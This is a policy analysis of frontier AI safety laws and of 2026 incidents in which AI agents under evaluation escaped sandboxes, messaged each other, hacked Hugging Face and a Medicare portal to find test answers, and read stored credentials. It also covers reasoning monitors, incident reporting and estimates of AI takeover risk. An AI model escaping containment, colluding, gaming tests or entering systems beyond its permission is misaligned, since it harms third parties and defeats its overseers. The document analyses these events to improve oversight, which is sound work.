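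### Objections and replies

Critics object that the thresholds are too vague to enforce. Words such as "substantially" make it easy for a company to decide that a worrying result falls just short. Legal terms can be just as unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report is still not settled.

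Supporters can reply that precise thresholds would soon be outdated and that regulators can fill in the details later. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. That helps only if the official can write testable requirements. Judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks is harder than judging whether a company followed its own procedure.

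Self-assessment is a more fundamental problem. Under SB 53, the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. It must describe any use of outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. The company usually knows the model best and can test it before anyone else, but it loses money if the result delays a release.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they comply with their framework. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. Because the developer would choose and retain the verifier, a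 strict verifier might lose business. The bill tries to limit this risk through federal licensing and annual reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

Tests may also fail to keep up with the models. OpenAI's first Critical rating in cyber came about seven months after its first High rating. That leaves little time to design, check and agree on a new test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

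Developers can partly compensate by testing earlier and more often. The EU code requires lighter evaluations at set points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. Companies can also apply the stricter safeguards when a test is inconclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This is sensible, but it becomes expensive if tests can rarely rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and a company under competitive pressure may then be tempted to relax the threshold. Better safeguards could still fail, so a plan for that would still be necessary. Mengesha's complaint that the frameworks include no joint crisis response applies to even the strictest of them.

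Laws such as SB 53 may only codify what companies already do. Many of the developers SB 53 covers had a framework before it passed, and a company that must follow its own framework can still choose an undemanding one. METR had expected outsiders to seek higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

Codifying existing practice still has some value. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and a developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also covers companies that made no voluntary commitments, which matters if one careless developer can cause the harm. But $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, and a company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

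### Where the federal bills stand

Congress had not agreed on a federal law for frontier models by early December 2026. AP reported no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in final legislation, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time they deployed it, but the bill wouldn't require the government to test models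 before release.

The main dispute is over state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are central to SB 53 and RAISE. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't endorsed the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

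Other proposals would go further on testing before release:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the Department of Energy test models above the same computing threshold for dangerous behaviour. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.
- A draft by Senate negotiators would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
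- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal standards in October, with continuous testing and independent audits before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes this as a framework, and it isn't yet a bill.

A testing requirement could still have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

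Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even a bill that every Democrat supports would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, far more than the Democrats will have.

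President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. His administration has also opposed state laws of this kind. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah Republican's bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

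## The 2026 agent incidents: known precautions and late reporting

Developers have to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and in 2026 some of those tests caused harm. Models from at least four companies entered outsiders' computer systems without permission during their developers' evaluations. The models were working as AI agents, able to use software tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

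### What happened, and who knew when

On 18 June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in an internal test. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's private data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

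The July incident was much larger. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software in a closed-off test environment with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

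OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside computers.

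Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios notes. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Rankiteo, a website that tracks security incidents. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which OpenAI hadn't made public (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

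| Case | Event | Company knew | Told those affected or a government | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July (early signs from late May) | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, wiki | Not established | Weeks before the public | Not established | 4 September, from outside researchers |
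| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (reached two of the three) | 30 July |
| Meta | Months before disclosure | Not established | Not established | By 26 August |
| Google, three companies | Not established | Not established | Not established | 19 September |

Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breach but began telling the victims within days of finding it. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and another 30 to report it. The company told the Australian government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

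The warning was then delayed in Canberra. OpenAI sent it to a mailbox for security tips from the public, according to emails and texts tabled in parliament (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

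The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks. OpenAI had an established procedure for security incidents and handled Hugging Face as one, but it treated the wiki posts as a research finding about misalignment, for which it had no regular reporting process.

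### One contractor, two companies

Anthropic's and Google's breaches happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that designs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In both cases, a configuration error left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise.

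OpenAI's cases were different. The agents in its Hugging Face test broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. Its Medicare agent, however, needed internet access for its research. Axios does not say what caused Meta's breach.

Irregular's role suggests that a shared warning could have protected more than one client. If anyone had noticed the open connection in April, Irregular could have checked every test it ran, and Anthropic could have avoided its later breaches. Whether Google could have avoided its breach depends on when it happened. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, so a Google test after that date should have been safe, but the warning came too late for an earlier one.

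But companies can only share what they have noticed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the error until Anthropic searched its records in July. After OpenAI went public, Anthropic needed only three days to find all of its own incidents. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had understood and shared this at the time, Anthropic might have begun its search two months earlier.

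### Which precautions would have worked

The Singapore Consensus, the statement of research priorities discussed earlier, claims that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It dates from July 2026, before most of the cases in this section became public, so these cases are a reasonable test of the claim.

The precautions Anthropic identifies for its own cases are ordinary ones that require no new research. The company says that checking every route to the internet before the test, watching the logs as it ran, and reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. It also thinks that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have helped.

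Checking the connection would have been far more efficient than reading transcripts at random, because one check could reveal the error before any model had used it. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a breach, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one.

The models did not reliably restrain themselves. The oldest Anthropic model involved recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a hint of improvement in this but cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

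The Hugging Face attack is a more mixed case. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring available at the time would have worked, because OpenAI has since used its findings from the incident to improve it.

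OpenAI had also learned from an earlier model that long-running agents could fail in ways its usual tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company paused that model and restored limited access only after adding monitoring that covered the model's whole sequence of actions. Also on 20 July, OpenAI's investigators linked the Hugging Face attack to the company's own agents.

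People missed warnings too. After the team's observation in late May, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Better escalation could have stopped the tests at any of these points.

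Other parts of the incident were harder to prevent. OpenAI had checked the sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time, so the company had no fix to install. The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Removing them would have taken away much of the motive for cheating, but a test of new abilities needs some tasks that earlier models couldn't do. A safer option is to train models to stop and report that they are stuck, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

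The Medicare breach is the hardest to judge. Sealing off the agent would have made its research impossible. Live monitoring might have caught its repeated attempts to get past the blocks, and a better-protected portal might have kept it out. Gallagher has since asked for the data to move to a newer government platform.

So the claim holds for the configuration errors and for much of what went wrong at OpenAI, although precautions look more obvious in hindsight. In the toy calculation, the monitors may have had a high effectiveness, *e*, but OpenAI hadn't applied them where they were needed.

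### Why the companies hadn't used them

Companies switch off some safeguards in these tests to measure what the model itself can do, since a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about its abilities. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Using that setup in July could have prevented the incident but would also have changed what the test measured. The need to measure ability doesn't explain the lack of monitors, because software that only reads a model's reasoning needn't affect its score.

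Monitoring uses computing power, and every pause delays the research. OpenAI says that its security work after the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If the staff on call on 27 June had stopped the test and it had turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would have borne the delay. Instead the test continued, and Hugging Face bore much of the damage.

Hiring a contractor made responsibility less clear. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and either company could have caught it. A test with fictional targets also seems harmless, so it may get less scrutiny than a customer product. Anthropic now says test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

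### What companies and governments changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tool use. The requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, because staff who are unsure are now expected to pause. OpenAI also paused some training and moved staff to safety and security work.

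Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and began discussing an outside review with METR. It later paused some training and made organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (The Tribune, *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*). Employees can now flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it can help attackers, which is a reason to delay public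 notice but not to delay telling the victim.

OpenAI argued that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web disputes this, noting that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. US state laws would have helped little in the Medicare case, because a breach of a statistics portal hardly meets the conditions for California's 24-hour deadline, and New York's law wasn't yet in force.

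Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents and whether OpenAI broke the law. The taskforce's findings will inform the AI safety legislation that the Labor government plans for 2027. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

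### Mengesha's case for a joint plan

Most of these changes affect one company at a time. Frontier safety frameworks do too, as Mengesha complains, and they leave out the cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments that would have to respond alongside developers when prevention fails.

Mengesha thinks companies' incentives explain the gap. Like other safety work, a joint response benefits everyone, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, restrict a product or keep people on standby. Companies also benefit from vagueness, because a published trigger limits their managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed too little when they were unsure where the danger point was, even though they wanted to cooperate. Uncertainty about what others would do made each person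 less willing to contribute, and he expects AI companies to behave similarly.

Other dangerous fields have partly solved this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to do something similar for AI:

1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses scenarios, and a public authority keeps them in a library.
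2. Companies and government agencies file "if-then" plans for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
4. Good plans earn benefits, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.
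5. Drills and real incidents show what to change in the library and the plans.

This might have helped with the Medicare breach. If the library had included a case in which an agent under test enters a government system and its developer finds out weeks later, OpenAI might have planned to email the agency's public mailbox. Services Australia's plan would have shown that staff checked that mailbox once a day. The registry could then have noticed the possible delay and asked for a named contact who was always on call, and a drill would have shown whether anyone answered.

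If the revised plan had set a 24-hour deadline and OpenAI had kept to it, Australia would have heard about the breach on 12 August instead of 10 September. A matching plan within the government could have removed most of the nine days before the Prime Minister's office found out. The registry wouldn't have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice it.

A plan could also have helped after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. Every developer could have promised in advance to search its logs after such an announcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. A search might have revealed the connection a few days earlier, when OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own systems.

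### Objections to the registry

Detailed response plans could reveal weaknesses to attackers and secrets to competitors. Mengesha would open the scenario library widely but restrict access to the plans. This reduces the risk, but it puts many organisations' plans in one place, which would need strong protection. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

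Mengesha concedes that companies might also file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a sincere plan may not be enough. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it is now strengthening, but still let the tests continue after several warnings. Unannounced drills would be a better check than reading the filings, and a bond would give companies a financial reason to take them seriously. But someone would have to decide whether a trigger had been met, and a company about to lose its bond would probably dispute the decision.

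A basic registry could be fairly cheap. Mengesha says it needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. The larger costs would fall on the participants, who would have to keep staff available and act on false alarms. A voluntary registry may therefore be weakened by the same incentives it is meant to correct. Most of the rewards and penalties that might persuade reluctant companies to join would require a government.

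In these incidents, checking an internet connection or switching on an existing monitor would probably have done more good than any registry, and at less cost. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for the gravest risks but argues that some failures will happen anyway. Planning for those failures can also help with prevention, because a plan that had other companies check their tests after one company's breach could prevent the next one.

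Choosing who runs the registry is difficult because companies might push for narrow scenarios and an agency might use it to expand its powers. An AI safety institute would understand the models, but a national cybersecurity agency is more likely to have staff on duty at night. Mengesha doesn't think a global registry is realistic yet and suggests starting within one country, between two allies or among a group of companies. Australia would be a reasonable place to try it, since its taskforce already brings together its cybersecurity agency, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

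## Whether research or political will is the bottleneck

In several of the 2026 incidents, companies had failed to use precautions that already existed. If that is typical, more research may not be what AI safety needs most. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, makes this case from his experience of running CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. His argument has four steps:

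1. Developers and governments already know of many practices that would reduce the risk.
2. Companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them, so governments have to enforce them.
3. Governments don't do so, mainly because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.
4. People who work on AI safety put too little effort into those conversations, so extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research.

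Segerie discloses that his own organisation does this kind of advocacy. He doesn't want research to stop. He puts the American ratio at about 3.6 AI governance researchers per advocate, based on an estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. He would like the ratio to be one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. To reach one to one, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates.

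### The methods that already exist

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well developers manage risk, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35%. Segerie reports that a company combining the industry's best practices would score 59%. The 24-point difference supports his claim, because each of those practices is already in use at at least one company. The ratings don't show whether the other 41 points are missing because companies are unwilling to do more or because nobody knows how.

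DNA synthesis screening is one of Segerie's clearest examples. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. The method is fairly cheap, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but Segerie says no country requires it.

He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research. Five years ago Shlegeris expected that preventing harm from misaligned AI would take fundamental insights. He now thinks about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many companies will carry out. A reader of the essay recalled that Shlegeris had in mind systems of roughly human ability rather than much more capable ones.

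Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. This weakens his argument, because the known practices work best against dangers such as biological weapons, which worry him less than losing control of AI.

Technical methods can also fall short after governments have acted. The EU requires AI-generated text to be marked, but watermarks are still unreliable in short passages. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, partly because models more often exploited loopholes in the tests. Segerie replies that mandatory tests and incident reports would at least reveal when current methods stop working.

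Some of the missing work is ordinary engineering. Anthropic has published a method called constitutional classifiers, which uses filters to block dangerous questions and answers. Segerie complains that more than a year later there was no ready-made version for other companies to install, so each safety team had to build its own. A shared version would reduce duplication and make it easier for a reluctant company to agree to use the filters.

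### Whether companies will act without enforcement

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests that companies may abandon published commitments under competitive pressure. But companies do adopt some precautions voluntarily. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a law. Companies are most likely to do so when a measure is cheap or protects the company itself. Enforcement therefore matters most for measures that delay a release and mainly protect other people.

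Passing a law may not be enough. Segerie fears that the EU could fail to impose meaningful penalties under the AI Act, even on companies that plainly break it. He thinks this has already happened with the EU's social media rules. He also cites Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying and counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The figures show who had access, but not whether the meetings changed any decisions.

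Regulators also need methods for applying laws that have already passed. The EU has adopted the AI Act, but its AI Office still needs research to apply it well, and CeSIA is helping the office develop tests for harmful manipulation.

### What policymakers know and believe

Segerie measures political will by how far policymakers have moved through four levels. At the first, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At the second, they are convinced of it themselves. At the third, they push for safety, and at the fourth, they do so even when it somewhat harms their own interests. He estimates, from his own impression rather than a survey, that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached the first level.

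He has better figures for the US Congress, where 40 of the 535 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number doubles about every 5.5 months, but growth from four or five members to 40 in about 40 months means a doubling roughly once a year. The faster rate may describe only a recent period. If it continued, half of Congress would have raised the subject by late 2027, or by 2029 at the slower rate. Even then, many of them might oppose regulation. Segerie counts only about three members who push for safety even when it hurts them politically.

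Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance to show how rarely the gravest risks come up. "Cyber" appeared in 518, but only 32 mentioned biological risk, 15 used the word "superintelligence" and one used "takeover". The result depends heavily on what counts as a mention. A reader then had an AI model classify the submissions by meaning, and it found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or similar concerns. Segerie looked again and found about nine that described a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future.

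A group may also understand a risk and choose not to name it. CeSIA declined to sign a joint submission by about ten organisations because it named no specific risk. Segerie says these organisations took catastrophic risk seriously in private. They worried that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in.

Some policymakers have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after the 2026 summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI because they regard the idea as American imperialism. Segerie thinks this calls for advocates independent of American companies rather than more papers. But he also notes that Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report, so research may have helped.

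The evidence on persuasion is discouraging. Segerie cites a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from different people. But the study could also mean that such conversations achieve little, and he cites no research on how repeated briefings affect ministers or their advisers.

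His most encouraging example is from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together MPs from several parties, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. That is a large result for one person, though hearings aren't legislation.

Advocacy can also backfire. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* (2025), Dickens supports more advocacy but accepts that talk about AI's importance has encouraged people to build it. He thinks advocates could have avoided this by stressing the danger instead. Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can lead to racing and to new AI companies such as OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees but replies that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice.

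Segerie doubts that a dramatic incident would persuade policymakers faster than years of meetings, because people who don't already understand the danger may not see what an incident means or what to do about it. The July 2026 incidents became public after he published the essay, and by early December Congress had still not agreed on a law for frontier models. This fits his view, though legislation often takes longer than five months.

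### Greenblatt's estimates of what political will could achieve

Segerie cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who estimated the chance that AI systems would take control from humans under different levels of effort to prevent it in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Plan D, which Segerie considers close to today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures, without much support from management or governments. Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover under Plan D at about 45%.

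Plan A assumes a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and enough of a slowdown to allow much more safety work. Greenblatt put the risk in that case at about 7%, an 84% reduction. The plans in between need less cooperation. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies get far enough ahead to spend time on safety. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to slow down, perhaps by several months.

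These are one researcher's judgements. Segerie trusts them partly because Greenblatt has a good record of forecasting AI capabilities, but his estimates of takeover risk can't be checked the same way because no takeover has ever happened. Greenblatt has also become less optimistic about Plan A. Segerie reports his newer figure as about 19%, which would make the reduction 58%. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt wrote that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of implementation and on how robust and focused the political will is.

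The estimates don't isolate the effect of political will either. Plan A lowers the risk partly by giving researchers time to develop safety methods and companies time to apply them. If that research failed, a slowdown would only postpone much of the danger.

They also don't show whether the next person should become an advocate or a researcher. If advocates raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one percentage point, the overall risk would fall by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's original estimates, or 0.26 on the newer ones. Researchers who reduced the risk within Plan D from 45% to 44.5% would achieve slightly more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people either result would take, so Segerie's conclusion about extra effort doesn't follow from the size of the gap between the plans.

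### What the nuclear test ban required

The history of nuclear treaties is the best argument for doing research before the political will exists. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from their radioactive debris, but a small underground test was hard to distinguish from an earthquake. In 1960, the US government expanded a research programme called Vela Uniform to solve this problem.

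Seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes in several ways. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. An explosion also produces weaker waves along the Earth's surface than an earthquake that sends equally strong waves through the interior.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, supported by a worldwide monitoring network that includes seismic stations.

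This precedent also supports part of Segerie's argument. Governments paid for the research because they were already negotiating, so some political will came first. By 1982, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden were arguing in *Scientific American* that existing methods could verify a complete ban, but governments took another 14 years to agree on one. The US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, and it still hasn't entered into force. Although verification was a serious obstacle in 1963, politics explains much more of the later delay.

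Research came before negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors at the gates of a missile factory checked that banned weapons weren't leaving it. Henrietta Toivanen (2020) concluded in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* that this method wouldn't have been ready in time without the earlier research.

An AI agreement may leave little time to catch up. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario to which Greenblatt contributed, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Segerie, the scenario depends on the two countries reaching an agreement by 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, not a prediction.

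The two governments would need to check each other's compliance. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They conclude that many of the technologies still need development or serious attempts to defeat them. The main gaps are:

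- **Hidden computing.** Inspectors need reliable ways to find chips and data centres that a country hasn't declared.
- **The use of declared chips.** They need to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, without learning military or commercial secrets.
- **Tampering.** Monitoring devices have to keep working when the government that controls the building wants to deceive them.
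- **Better algorithms.** A more efficient training method lets a country do more with fewer chips, and researchers can develop one without producing any signal as distinctive as an underground explosion.

Segerie thinks basic verification is already good enough to begin. That may be true for a limited agreement, under which inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use at large, declared data centres. The 1963 treaty similarly covered only the tests that countries could detect. A broader agreement would depend on methods that still need work. If funding for those methods waits until there is a treaty, negotiators could again have to leave out what they cannot verify.

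### Acting before the evidence is complete

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. In the year between the report's first two editions, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. A slow study may therefore describe models that companies have already replaced.

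A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a rule costs *K* whether or not a danger is real. The danger is real with probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and the rule would prevent a share *e* of that harm. The rule is worth having if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *K*.

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the rule and the rule would prevent 80% of it, a probability above 0.125% justifies acting. If the rule would prevent only 1%, the probability has to exceed 10%. A very large potential harm can therefore justify acting on weak evidence, but much less easily if the rule would prevent little of the harm.

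Ball supports light regulation partly because he thinks *p* is low and expects *K* to be high, since an incompetent or self-serving government could lock in bad rules. Segerie thinks the chance of a takeover may be about 50%, which makes the harm from a bad rule look small by comparison. Dickens is less worried about bad rules because legislators can change them. His brief review of historical cases suggested that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, though he also found counterexamples.

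Two 2025 papers address the dilemma with different emphases. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on letting evidence guide decisions. They wrote for governments with very different aims, including the EU, which had passed extensive rules, and the Trump administration, which wanted American dominance in AI.

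The two groups agree on much of what governments should do next, and both want rules that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They found that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including the US, China and the EU, could do substantially more. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing models before release, monitoring for harm afterwards, more disclosure of safety practices, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and Bommasani both later joined the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

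Rules of this kind ease the dilemma because they are usually less burdensome than restrictions on a model and help governments estimate *p* and *e*. They also make it harder to say whether research or political will is the bottleneck, because researchers need information that companies may not volunteer, and legislators need enough political will to require its disclosure.

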